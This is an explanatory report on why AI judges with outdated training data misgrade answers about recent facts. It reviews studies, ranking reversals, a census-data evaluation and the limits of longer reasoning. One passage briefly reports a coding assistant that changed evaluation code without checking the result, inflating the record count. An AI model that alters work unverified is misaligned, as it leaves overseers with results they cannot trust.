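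Later training seems unlikely to remove the habit. Google DeepMind's companion post, *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, compared versions of Gemini with only pre-training and supervised fine-tuning to the released models, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The two behaved much alike on a range of safety tests, though the post warned against assuming that this holds for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

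It is less clear how far other model families share the disbelief itself. The June post describes date confusion as something that Gemini has and other models lack. But a commenter on Google DeepMind's post ran a quick test of two of Google's open Gemma models against Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, and found that the Gemma models did doubt the date, though not much more than Qwen did. This suggests that a judge from another company may have the same problem in a milder form. It doesn't show that Gemini is typical, because the commenter gave no figures and tested Gemma rather than Gemini. If a judge returns only a grade, its user can't tell whether it took the answer for fiction.

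### Old facts that outweigh newer ones

A judge can also be wrong about a change that its training data includes. When a fact changes shortly before the cutoff, the data contains years of text stating the old version and only a little stating the new one. Suppose 400 sentences name a country's former prime minister as the current one, and 100 name the successor. A model that predicted this text perfectly, with no information about when each sentence was written, would name the former prime minister 80% of the time. Cheng and colleagues found this kind of bias towards older versions when they tested models on Wikipedia pages.

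In *When Facts Change*, Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on facts that had changed, such as the maximum time a cloud service keeps data. They based as many as 922 questions on product updates from Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and on World Health Organization reports of disease outbreaks. For each model, the correct answer was the newest one published before that model's declared cutoff, so the model could have learned it.

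When the models had to produce an answer, they were right only 12–51% of the time, depending on the model and the subject. In 23–54% of cases, they gave an outdated answer. Accuracy was up to 31 percentage points lower on changed facts than on comparable unchanged ones.

The researchers then took the questions each model had answered with outdated information and asked them again as multiple choice. On average, the models picked the current answer in 45% of cases for Amazon's services, 41% for Microsoft's and 32% for the outbreak reports. Nakshatri and colleagues conclude that the newer fact is often in a model's weights, but that the model recalls the older one when it isn't given options.

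That is probably true of some cases, but the figures overstate how many. If a question has four options, random guessing is right 25% of the time, which is not far below 32%. A model might also guess well without knowing the fact, because cloud companies tend to raise their limits over time and the largest option is often the current one. In the remaining cases, the model may never have learned the update, especially if it came out just before the cutoff.

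Another result fits a recall problem better. Adding the exact product, topic and feature to an open question generally improved accuracy, by up to 11 points, while adding the current date generally did not help. More specific wording can't supply a fact that the weights lack, though it can clarify the question.

The test closest to pointwise grading used pairs of yes-or-no questions, one asking the model to confirm the current fact and the other asking it to confirm a false one. The model scored only if it got both right, which random guessing would do 25% of the time. On Amazon's services, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick got 81% of the pairs right when the fact had never changed and 40% when it had. GPT-5-mini fell from 66% to 43%. So a large part of the problem remains even when the model sees the current answer written out, as a judge does.

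Such a mistake counts as a staleness error if the fact changed in the last few months before the cutoff. If it changed five years earlier, the mistake is a recall error, because the judge's training data included plenty of up-to-date text.

Pairwise grading may be even harder when one of the two answers is out of date, because the judge then sees the old fact alongside the new one. Nakshatri and colleagues looked at the multiple-choice questions whose wrong options included a fact that had since been replaced. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on these was about 15 points lower than on the full set, both for Amazon's services and for the outbreak reports, so wrong answers seem to mislead the model more when they used to be correct.

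## How often judges make this error

Researchers have measured parts of this problem for particular judges and sets of claims, but those measurements don't give a general rate of staleness errors. A single rate would not mean much anyway, because a judge that marks algebra homework will almost never make such an error, while one that marks answers about last week's news could mark most of the correct ones wrong. It is more useful to break the rate into factors that can be estimated for a particular use.

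### Three factors

For false rejections, the share of correct answers that a judge marks wrong because its knowledge is out of date is:

post-cutoff share × unknown share × rejection share

Suppose 10% of correct answers rest on post-cutoff facts (the post-cutoff share), the judge doesn't know the facts behind 90% of those answers (the unknown share), and it rejects 60% of the answers with unknown facts because it doesn't know them (the rejection share). The judge then wrongly fails 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 5.4% of all correct answers.

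Each factor applies only to the answers that remain after the previous one, so the multiplication doesn't assume that the factors are independent. But all three figures have to describe the same judge and the same kind of question. A rejection share measured on political news may be wrong for questions about software versions.

The post-cutoff share varies the most. Time-sensitive questions made up 2% to 20% of each of the five benchmarks that Jiang and colleagues examined, and only some of those answers will have changed since the judge's cutoff. So 10% is probably high for a general-knowledge test and far too low for a test about current affairs. The share also grows with time since the cutoff. If companies replace their chief executive every five years on average, as in the earlier example, and the other two factors stay at 90% and 60%, the judge would wrongly fail about 1% of correct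 answers about chief executives one month after its cutoff and 24% after three years.

AI judges probably don't know close to 90% of news from after their training cutoff. The one model that Pęzik and colleagues examined closely got less than full marks on 92% of questions about events after its cutoff. The unknown share should be lower for events announced in advance, such as elections and football fixtures.

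The rejection share is the hardest to estimate. Sun and colleagues kept only claims that the models got wrong, so the steady rejections they measured overstate it. The share also depends on whether the judge may answer "can't tell".

The formula for false acceptances is similar but starts from wrong answers. It multiplies the share of wrong answers that are merely outdated, the share of those for which the judge hasn't learned the newer fact, and the share of those that it accepts. This last share could easily be higher than the rejection share, because the judge often learned the outdated answer as the correct one.

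### Fact-checking claims from 2025

*RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested how well seven language models could label claims as true, false or unknown. Most of the roughly 6,000 claims came from fact-checking websites such as Snopes and PolitiFact. To measure the effect of the training cutoff, the researchers compared results on claims from before 2024 with results on claims from 2025. GPT-4o scored 70.07 on the earlier claims and 48.74 on the later ones.

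The paper calls this a drop in accuracy, but the figures are macro F1 scores. The F1 score for true claims combines the share of claims labeled true that are actually true with the share of true claims that the model labels true. Macro F1 averages this with the F1 score for false claims. The paper also reports the correlation between verdicts and truth, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for random ones. GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.405 to −0.022, so its verdicts on the 2025 claims were no better than chance.

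| Model | Score, before 2024 | Score, 2025 | "Unknown", before 2024 | "Unknown", 2025 | Score on event claims, all years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.9 | 45.4 | 8% | 30% | 42.5 |
| Moonshot-V1 | 68.6 | 51.6 | 7% | 14% | 52.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69.8 | 54.2 | 8% | 19% | 55.9 |
| Qwen-Plus | 64.8 | 51.9 | 11% | 21% | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 70.1 | 48.7 | 8% | 29% | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.4 | 48.5 | 11% | 29% | 43.9 |
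| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.9 | 64.4 | 6% | 9% | 63.1 |

The rise in "unknown" replies is evidence that missing knowledge lowered the scores on 2025 claims, but the last column suggests that the mix of claims could also explain the drop. The benchmark's claims cover general knowledge, rumours and reported events. Every model's score on the 2025 claims is within five points of its score on event claims from all years. Much of the general knowledge comes from older question-answering benchmarks, so the 2025 claims probably include more events and less general knowledge. If so, scores would have fallen even if the cutoff made no difference.

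The two explanations overlap, since event claims may be hard partly because many are recent. Comparing old event claims with new ones would help separate the explanations, but Yang and colleagues report only the overall split by date.

A larger share of picture-based claims in 2025 could also have lowered the scores. About 42% of the claims come with an image or other media, and GPT-4o replied "unknown" to 36% of those when it saw only the text.

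Chance is a less likely explanation for the 21-point fall in GPT-4o's score. The exact "unknown" rates for 2025 are all multiples of 0.25%, which suggests a sample of 400 claims. With a sample that size, a score should be accurate to within about five points.

The cutoff also doesn't fully explain why some models lost so much more than others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, so it could have learned almost nothing about that year, yet it lost about 9 points while Llama 3.1 70B lost 22. Claude may be better at judging what is plausible. It may also have known more about 2024, which would help with claims from early 2025 that follow on from earlier events.

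These results don't show what share of the errors were true claims that a model rejected, because the scores count those together with false claims that it accepted. They do show that letting models abstain only partly solves the problem. The models were prompted to answer "unknown" if they had no evidence either way, but GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 71% of the 2025 claims.

### Rating claims about unfamiliar events

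In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (October 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, whose training data ends in October 2023, on claims about eight later events, such as the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore in March 2024. The researchers compiled 40 true claims, and GPT-4o wrote 240 false ones. GPT-4o-mini rated how believable each claim was, from 1 to 7, while playing the part of 50 simulated American adults. The study reports results for true and false claims separately.

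Without special instructions, the model rated true claims 4.03 on average and false ones 3.25, a gap of 0.77 before rounding. The average for true claims was almost neutral, since 4 is the middle of the scale. Yet when Sun and colleagues asked the same model for verdicts, it rejected 86% of their true claims in all ten runs. Their selection of claims explains some of this contrast, but the format may matter as well. A judge that has to choose between "correct" and "incorrect" can't give a neutral rating, so a slight leaning towards "incorrect" becomes a rejection.

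The researchers also asked the model what basis it had for judging each false claim. It reported no reliable basis for 108 of them. For another 122, it reported general knowledge of the topic, such as knowing enough about the World Economic Forum to doubt that it implants microchips. The gap between true and false claims was 0.28 points for the first group and 1.27 for the second.

Both gaps use the same 40 true claims, so the difference between them comes entirely from the false claims. The model rated those 3.75 on average without topic knowledge and about 2.8 with it. Knowing the topic helped the model dismiss far-fetched false claims, but the comparison can't show whether it would also help the model accept something true and new.

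Some of the true claims were also about events before the model's cutoff. One states that the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, set up the policy programme Project 2025 in 2022, and another is about the programme's roots in a 1981 book. The model may therefore have rated the post-cutoff facts as less believable than the average of 4.03 suggests.

The purpose of the study was to test a briefing on manipulation tactics. From about 215,000 fact-checked claims, Guo and colleagues drew up 13 groups of tactics, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority, and described how common each was and which tended to occur together. Some versions of the briefing added a reminder that persuasive style is not evidence of falsehood. The table shows the average ratings for the true claims and for the 108 false claims that the model had no basis for judging:

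| Briefing | True claims | False claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.03 | 3.75 | 0.28 |
| Request to consider accuracy | 3.89 | 3.65 | 0.24 |
| Reminder about style | 4.19 | 3.78 | 0.41 |
| Manipulation tactics | 4.20 | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| Tactics and reminder | 4.69 | 3.03 | 1.66 |

Across all the claims, the full briefing widened the gap from 0.77 to 2.06 points. The chance that the model rated a random true claim above a random false one also rose, from 68% to 81%. The tactics alone did just as well on this measure (82%), so the reminder mainly raised the model's ratings of true claims, which still matters for a judge with a fixed pass mark.

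On a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the tactics without the reminder lowered the average rating for true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 and left the rating for false claims at 4.38. Its training data runs to January 2025, so the data may have covered many of the events. But the result suggests that warning a judge about manipulation can make false rejections more common.

A briefing like this probably wouldn't reduce ordinary staleness errors much. GPT-4o wrote 192 of the 240 false claims from prompts that supplied persuasion strategies, while the true claims were plain statements of fact, so the briefed model could tell them apart by style. Current and outdated answers usually look alike. For example, the wording of "Claude Sonnet 4" and "Claude 3.7 Sonnet" doesn't indicate which model is newer.

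### How a few errors reverse a ranking

An error rate of a few percent can decide which of two systems comes out ahead, because the errors tend to favour the same side. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the answers to 10 of them have changed since the judge's cutoff. System A is right on 9 of those 10 and on 81 of the others. System B gives the outdated answer to all 10 and is right on 83 of the others. The judge fails 6 of A's current answers and passes 8 of B's outdated ones:

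| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Changed questions, really correct | 9 | 0 |
| Changed questions, marked correct | 3 | 8 |
| Other questions, correct | 81 | 83 |
| Real total | 90 | 83 |
| Judge's total | 84 | 91 |

A's lead of 7 becomes a deficit of 7. The false rejections alone would have left A ahead by 84 to 83, so the reversal also depends on some of the false acceptances. In general, the ranking flips when the current answers that the judge fails and the outdated answers that it passes add up to more than the real lead. At the 5.4% rate worked out earlier, the judge would fail about 5 of A's 90 correct answers, and B would overtake A if the judge passed only three of B's outdated answers.

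The judge made 14 mistakes in 200 verdicts, or 7%. If those mistakes had been random, A would have scored about 84 and B about 78, and A's lead would have shrunk only from 7 points to 6. Adding questions would reduce random error further but wouldn't correct for the judge's outdated knowledge, so with 1,000 questions in the same proportions, A would lose by 70 points.

A routine check of the judge might miss this error. A person who graded all 200 answers correctly would agree with the judge 93% of the time, which most developers would consider very good. Scoring the ten changed questions separately would make the error much clearer, because the judge puts B ahead 8 to 3 on them when A is actually ahead 9 to 0. With only ten questions, someone could check them by hand.

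This error is especially likely when a judge compares a new model with an older one. A judge about as old as the older model probably shares much of its outdated information.

### Census data that the judges took for invented

Something similar seems to have happened in February 2026, in an evaluation that the developer Brock Webb recorded in his project log. The log is one developer's working record, not a controlled study of judges or a Census Bureau publication. Webb says in his slides for a later talk, *Building with MCP, Agentic Systems, and Open Data* (2026), that his opinions are not the bureau's.

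Webb was building a tool that lets language models look up figures from the American Community Survey, a continuous survey run by the US Census Bureau. The tool also supplies expert notes on when a figure is reliable enough to use. To test it, he gave 39 questions, such as what the population of California is, to a language model on its own and to one with the tool.

Three AI judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then scored both answers to each question from 0 to 2 on five criteria. According to *FCSM 2026 Talk Notes* (2026), each judge made six passes, three with each order of the answers, because judges can favour whichever answer comes first. Six passes by three judges over 39 questions gave 702 records.

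The Census Bureau released its 2020–2024 estimates on 29 January, two weeks before the test, and the system with the tool cited them. In the judges' training data, the newest edition covered 2019–2023, and all three judges treated the new data as hallucinated (log entry *DEC-4B-022*, 2026). On the criterion for choosing the right data, the system with the tool scored 0.96 and the model on its own scored 1.35 (p = 0.004; a difference this large would be very unlikely if the two systems performed equally).

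Both scores are almost certainly averages on the 0–2 scale, although the entry labels them "d", the usual symbol for a standardised effect size. *Claude Code Task* (2026), a set of instructions for an AI coding assistant, gives the effect size separately as −0.51.

The p-value shows that the gap is unlikely to be chance, but not that the training cutoff caused it. The evidence for that cause is the judges' objections to the new data, and neither log entry records how many answers they objected to. Under the project's scoring rules, citing the wrong edition earns a 0, so a judge that marks a real edition as nonexistent can cut a perfect score from 2 to 0. Even 8 such cuts among the 39 answers would turn a tie into a gap of about this size.

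Developers often use judges from several companies so that their individual biases cancel out. That didn't help here. All three judges had finished training before the release, so their agreement was not independent confirmation that the data was invented.

The run also truncated 92 of the 234 outputs from Google's judge (39%) because the length limit was too low. The missing verdicts could have shifted the averages, particularly if the judge wrote more about answers it disliked. But the judges from Anthropic and OpenAI made the same objection to the new data, so the truncation is unlikely to be the main cause.

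#### The re-run

Webb added a line to the start of the judges' prompt that gave the date as 13 February 2026 and told them to score "based on data availability as of this date". He left out any list of new census releases to avoid steering the judges towards the tool's answers. He then prepared to rerun all 702 gradings.

The re-run also raised the length limit for Google's judge and retried any output that was cut off, so that judge's scores could have changed because of these fixes or the new prompt. For the other two judges, only the prompt changed. Comparing their scores before and after would nearly isolate the effect of the date line, but the scores logged two days later combine all three judges.

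*RAG Ablation Findings* (2026) gives scores of 1.13 for the model on its own and 1.58 for the model with the tool. This puts the better-informed system 0.45 points ahead, after it had been 0.39 behind. That change would be expected if the date line had worked, but the entry doesn't state that the scores come from the re-run.

If they do, the 0.22-point drop for the model on its own is notable, because its answers should have been the same as before. Perhaps judges that now accepted the new edition marked down answers that cited the old one. The repair of Google's outputs could also have contributed. Record-keeping is another concern. According to the talk notes, the data from this phase at one point contained 2,821 records instead of 702, after the coding assistant changed the code without checking the result.

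#### Why the later results don't settle it

On 16 February, Webb abandoned the design because only one of its three systems had a tool to look up data, which was a more basic flaw. The third system, which he had added by then, was a model that received passages from Census Bureau handbooks, and it sent users to the bureau's website in 33 of its 39 answers. In *ADR-011*, Webb (2026) concluded that the test had measured access to tools rather than the value of the expert notes. He archived all the results, gave all three systems the same data tools and generated new answers.

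*Pragmatics as Point-of-Decision Expert Judgment for Federal Statistical Data* (Webb, 2026) reports that in the redesigned test, the system with the expert notes beat the model without them on the first criterion, with an effect size of 0.54. This doesn't prove that the judges had stopped penalising the new data, because all three systems could now look up the 2020–2024 estimates. A judge that still thought the estimates were invented could have penalised all three systems. Much of the bias would then cancel out, and the ranking could be right even if the judges were as out of date as before.

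The scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones either. The draft describes the 0–2 scale in one place as a choice between two answers, with 1 for a tie, and in another as a separate grade for each answer. It lists judges' preferences for longer answers, their own writing and answers in a particular position as limitations, but not their outdated knowledge.

The original 39 pairs of answers would still make a good test of the date line. Someone could give them to the same judges with and without the line, changing nothing else, and count how often each judge marks the 2020–2024 data as invented.

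## Why thinking longer does not supply a missing fact

Many judges reason at length before they give a verdict, and on difficult questions this tends to make them more accurate. One might hope that a judge with enough time to think would also catch its own staleness errors. There is a simple argument that it can't:

1. The fact is not in the judge's weights.
2. The fact is not in the judge's prompt.
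3. Deliberation only processes the weights and the prompt.
4. So deliberation cannot reveal the fact.

The third premise holds by definition, since a judge that looks something up while it reasons is also searching. If the first two also held for BugBot, because its training data ended in January 2025 and its prompt contained only the code change, an hour of reasoning could not have established that Anthropic had released the new Claude model. It might still have persuaded BugBot that a new model was likely by then, or that the name looked plausible. But the first two premises fail more often than one might expect, and thinking can help when they do.

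### The data-processing limit

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, prove a version of this argument for models that answer questions. (Test-time scaling means giving a trained model more computation when it answers.) They consider any procedure that queries a fixed model k times, chooses each query in the light of the earlier responses, and works out a final answer from the results. This covers both a long chain of reasoning and a vote over many separate attempts. Their symbols are:

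- c, the prompt
- A, the correct answer
- p̂, the trained model
- T_k, the transcript of all k queries and responses
- R̂, the final answer
- I(X; Y | c), the mutual information between X and Y given the prompt, which measures how much knowing Y reduces one's uncertainty about X, and is zero if Y is no help at all

The theorem is then:

I(A; R̂ | c) ≤ I(A; T_k | c) ≤ I(A; p̂ | c)

The model's reasoning transcript cannot contain more information about the truth than the model does, and the final answer cannot contain more than the transcript.

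Two worlds could be identical until a model's training ends, after which a company appoints Ms Silva as chief executive in one and Mr Okafor in the other. The model would have the same weights in both, so if someone asked it who runs the company, any given line of reasoning would be equally likely in both worlds. Nothing in the reasoning could therefore indicate which world the model is in. In the proof, each query depends only on the prompt and the transcript so far, and each response depends only on the query and the model, so the truth can affect the transcript only through the model. By the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, further processing can lose information about the truth but cannot add any.

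A second standard result, Fano's inequality, turns this into a minimum error rate. If there are m possible answers, all equally likely, then:

P(R̂ ≠ A | c) ≥ 1 − (I(A; p̂ | c) + log 2) / log m

For a model with no information about the answer and 1,000 possible answers, the right-hand side is 1 − log 2 / log 1,000, or 89.97%, so the model must be wrong at least about 90% of the time. The bound is loose, since a random guess among 1,000 answers is wrong 99.9% of the time. To be right half the time, the model's weights would have to hold about 4 bits of information about the answer, enough to narrow 1,000 candidates to about 60. The number of queries, k, doesn't appear in the formula, so a model that thinks ten times as long faces the same limit.

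Real questions rarely have equally likely answers. Zhao and colleagues give a more general bound that replaces log m in the numerator with the entropy of the answer, which measures how uncertain the answer is before anyone consults the model. If one answer is much more likely than the rest, the entropy is low and the bound is weak. A model asked whether a company still has the same chief executive a month after the model's cutoff can say yes and nearly always be right, without any information about the company from that month.

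### From a thousand answers to two verdicts

Zhao and colleagues don't apply their theorem to judges, so applying it to them goes beyond the paper. A pointwise judge usually chooses between two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect". With m = 2, the fraction in Fano's bound is at least 1, so the bound only requires the error rate to be at least zero, which is always true. Two-way verdicts therefore need a more direct argument.

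A judge's prompt also contains something that an ordinary question lacks, which is an answer written by someone who may know the fact. The argument has to assume that this text is no help either. Suppose, then, that neither the judge's weights nor the wording separates true claims about recent events from invented ones. The verdict depends only on the weights, the text and the randomness of sampling, so the judge must accept true and invented claims equally often. If it accepts a share a of each:

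- false rejections, as a share of true claims = 1 − a
- false acceptances, as a share of invented claims = a

The share of true claims the judge fails and the share of invented claims it passes always add up to 100%, however long it thinks. More thinking can change a, the share of claims it accepts, but this reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. A judge that accepts 30% of claims, whether true or invented, fails 70% of the true ones and passes 30% of the invented ones. If longer reasoning raises a to 60%, the judge fails 40% of the true claims and passes 60% of the invented ones.

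Overall accuracy can still improve. If 80% of the claims are true, the judge in this example goes from 38% accuracy to 56%, and it would reach 80% if it accepted everything. A researcher who looked only at accuracy might conclude that thinking had helped the judge find the facts, when it had only made the judge more lenient. An experiment should report results for true and invented claims separately.

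Taking the majority of several verdicts, another form of deliberation, strengthens whatever leaning the judge already has. If the judge rejects a particular true claim 70% of the time, the majority of 15 independent verdicts will reject it 95% of the time.

### Facts that the weights hold but the model can't recall

The first premise is hard to verify, because a model may fail to state a fact that its weights contain. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish such facts from ones the weights lack, testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

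To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact and had it either complete the next sentence or answer a question about the fact, without any reasoning. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the gradable responses from eight attempts at either task were right. To test whether the model knew the fact, they asked four questions without the Wikipedia text. Two went in the original direction (where did the band Oasis play its first gig?) and two in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). To count as knowing the fact, the model had to answer each of the four questions correctly in most of its attempts.

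The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. Yet they could not directly recall 26–34% of them, a share that fell to 11–12% when they were allowed to think. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not directly recall, but only 5–20% of the facts it had not stored.

Even that lower figure doesn't mean thinking produced facts from nothing. The model may have inferred the answer from related facts, made a lucky guess, or stored the fact in a way that the test missed. For the strongest models, the figure is also based on only about 40 to 110 facts (2–5% of 2,150).

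The study suggests that thinking longer helps with old but obscure facts, and much less with new ones. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that don't change, so their test contains no superseded ones. A model has not stored post-cutoff facts, so the 5–20% recovery rate for unstored facts is the closer guide. Even that rate is probably too high, because training data from before an event contains less related material to reason from. Facts from the last few months before the cutoff fall in between. The weights may hold a faint trace of them, and thinking helped most with rarely read subjects. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20 points for the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages, but by 11 points for the most-visited fifth.

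Judging an answer is also easier than producing one, because the judge only has to recognise it. Calderon and colleagues found that most models had more trouble with reverse questions than direct ones when answering unaided, but not when given multiple-choice options. A judge may therefore recognise a stored fact without much thought, so longer reasoning has less to recover. Nakshatri and colleagues found, using paired yes-or-no questions, that recognition is less reliable when a fact has changed.

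#### How thinking brings a fact to mind

Reasoning helps even with a question like where Oasis first played, which is odd because there is nothing to work out. In the test by Calderon and colleagues, the models trained to reason became more consistent when they thought. So thinking can't help mainly by making a model's answers more varied, which would make one of them more likely to be right.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, identified two other mechanisms, mostly through experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first depends only on the amount of computation. They replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler. Performance improved up to about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) of filler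 and then declined.

The second mechanism, which the researchers call factual priming, depends on what the reasoning contains. When they asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model got it wrong without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and reached the right name. The researchers then extracted the facts from the reasoning, removed any statement that gave the answer away, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. The model again named the right king, whereas filler of similar length didn't help. Across both sets of questions, short lists of facts like these recovered most of the benefit of reasoning.

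Both mechanisms help a model recall facts already stored in its weights. Priming could make matters worse when a fact has changed. A judge that lists a company's chief executives in order will end with the one who held the post at its cutoff, and the list may make that name seem more certain. This is only a prediction, because Gekhman and colleagues did not test facts that had changed.

Priming also fails if the model invents the facts it uses. The researchers used a model with web search to check the facts in each piece of reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41% of the final answers were correct when all the checked facts were right, but only 26% when at least one was wrong. Part of that gap arises because difficult questions cause errors in both the facts and the final answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. Keeping only the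 attempts with correct facts would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. That gain wouldn't come from deliberation alone, because the checker got information from the web.

Training can improve recall as well. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-20B to reason about trivia questions by rewarding it for correct answers. Its score on new questions from the same collection rose from 60% to 70%. On SimpleQA, which asks about more obscure facts, its score rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, a difference that could be chance. The gain was probably small because a model of this size has stored few of those facts to recall.

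### Facts that a judge can work out

A judge can work out some facts from after its cutoff using facts from before it. If its training data include the date of an upcoming election, for example, it can infer that the election has probably taken place. Pęzik and colleagues therefore excluded scheduled events from the questions they wrote to locate training cutoffs.

Knowing that an event was planned is different from knowing that it happened. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* includes a second grading prompt, for Wikipedia-style claims, that applies this distinction to models reasoning as of a past date. An answer may state that an event was scheduled or expected if people knew this at the time, but not that it has taken place or who won. A judge's inferences are limited in the same way. A judge trained in January 2020 would have known that the Tokyo Olympics were due to open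 that July, but it could not have worked out from its data, however long it reasoned, that they would open a year late. Even without a postponement, it could not have worked out who would win medals.

Careful reasoning might still help with changes that no one announced in advance. Suppose again that a company replaces its chief executive every five years on average, and that an answer names someone the judge has never heard of. Suppose also that the answering model names a new chief executive correctly half the time, and that it makes up a name 5% of the time whether or not the post has changed hands. These figures are invented. Three years after the judge's cutoff, the chance that the post has changed hands is 45%. The odds that the unfamiliar name is right are 0.45 × 0.5 to 0.05, or 4.5 to 1, so the answer is 82% likely to be correct. One month after the cutoff, when the chance of a change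 is 2%, the answer is 17% likely to be correct.

A judge that knew how much time had passed, and that the answering model seldom makes up names, could reason its way to accepting a correct name it had first rejected. It still would not know who runs the company, so it would accept a made-up name just as readily. It also might not reason this way unprompted, because models tend to assume that little time has passed since their training.

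### Clues in the answer

The second premise is that the prompt doesn't contain the fact, but the wording of an answer may still suggest whether its claim is true. Such clues may partly explain why GPT-4o-mini told true claims from false ones somewhat better than chance in the experiment by Guo and colleagues.

Asking a judge to take more care may do little to help it use such clues. In that experiment, a request to consider accuracy didn't help GPT-4o-mini and improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings only modestly. This is only indirect evidence about thinking time, because asking for care is different from allowing more reasoning.

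A judge can also look well informed about recent events when it isn't. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) compared how accurately models checked claims from before and after their training cutoffs. GPT-4o was right on 73% of the earlier claims and 80% of the later ones, while GPT-3.5 was right on 66% and 80%. These results seem to contradict Yang and colleagues' test, in which GPT-4o did no better than chance on claims from 2025.

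The measures may explain much of the difference. Fact-checkers mostly choose claims that turn out to be false. If 80% of the claims in a set are false, a judge that rejects everything will be 80% accurate, but its macro F1 score, the measure Yang and colleagues used, will be only 44 out of 100. The paper itself suggests that companies may have adjusted their models with human feedback after the stated cutoff. If so, the models' weights may have contained some newer facts, and the first premise would fail instead.

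#### The answering model's own reasoning

Some systems show the judge how the other model arrived at its answer, which in principle gives the judge more information. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had ten judges grade answers from the small model Qwen3-8B, with and without seeing its reasoning. On 500 questions from Natural Questions, only 23.2% of the answers were correct. The table shows how often three of the judges accepted an answer and how often they rejected a correct one. The last two columns are the reported share of wrongly rejected answers divided by 23.2%.

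| Judge | Accepted, answer only | Accepted, with reasoning | Correct answers failed, answer only | Correct answers failed, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58% | 88% | 16% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56% | 35% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% | 19% | 9% | 44% |

The weak judge became much more lenient and passed nearly every answer. The two strong judges agreed with the reference answers more often overall because they caught many more wrong answers, but they also rejected many more correct ones. Some of those rejections may have been right, since a few of the reference answers in Natural Questions are out of date, but Jiang and colleagues estimate that this affects only about 2.5% of the questions.

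When Tu and colleagues inserted irrelevant facts that made the reasoning less fluent, nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer. Inserting false facts instead made rejection even more likely. So a strong judge can use another model's reasoning when it has enough information to check the steps. If every step concerns an event after the judge's training cutoff, it can check only whether the reasoning is fluent and consistent, and an invented story can also meet those two criteria.

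### Withholding a verdict

A judge may also reason that the claim is about a recent event, that its own knowledge is old, and that it therefore can't tell whether the claim is true. This avoids an error without finding the fact, and the only outside information it needs is a rough idea of the date.

Models differ greatly in how readily they decline to answer. When Pęzik and colleagues asked about events after each model's measured cutoff, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the time and the small open model Gemma 3-4B only 13%. Neither model's training data could have included many of the answers, so the difference must come largely from how developers trained the models to handle uncertainty.

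Longer reasoning can make a model give more wrong answers or fewer. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, it reduced wrong answers for two of the 14 models, Grok-3 mini and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. But when Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer on SimpleQA, it switched to "I don't know" in 93% of cases and to the right answer in 7%. For the DeepSeek model, 89% of such changes were to "I don't know". Voting among several attempts had a similar effect. With 15 attempts per question instead of one, GPT-5-mini's share of wrong answers fell by about 8 percentage points, and roughly three-quarters of the errors that disappeared on SimpleQA became abstentions.

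Abstaining helps only if the judge's instructions permit it and someone deals with the unanswered cases. Leaving them out can produce the wrong ranking. In the earlier example of a 100-question test, the correct scores were 90 for system A and 83 for system B, but A led only because of ten questions whose answers had changed. If the judge abstains on those ten and the evaluator drops them, B wins by 83 to 81.

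### What happened when models thought for longer

Zhao and colleagues tested their 14 models without search on three sets of questions. SimpleQA (800 questions) covers obscure single facts, such as who won a particular engineering award in 2010. FACTS Parametric (600) reflects what people commonly search for. FRAMES (824) requires combining several facts, for example to name the Pink Floyd album released the year Picasso died.

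The researchers raised the reasoning-effort setting or the thinking-token limit on models that had one. For the others, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop thinking, which made it continue. They told most of the models to answer only if sure and otherwise to reply "I don't know". GPT-4o-mini graded the responses against reference answers, and its grades differed from those of human annotators in only 2 of 300 sampled cases.

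Before looking at longer thinking, it helps to see what a little of it did. The table compares accuracy with thinking switched off (or, for the GPT-5 models, set to its minimum) and with a short period of thinking:

| Model | SimpleQA, off | SimpleQA, short | FRAMES, off | FRAMES, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 14.6% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.0% | 22.1% | 22.0% | 47.1% |
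| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 16.9% | 32.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 50.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 8.3% | 17.0% |
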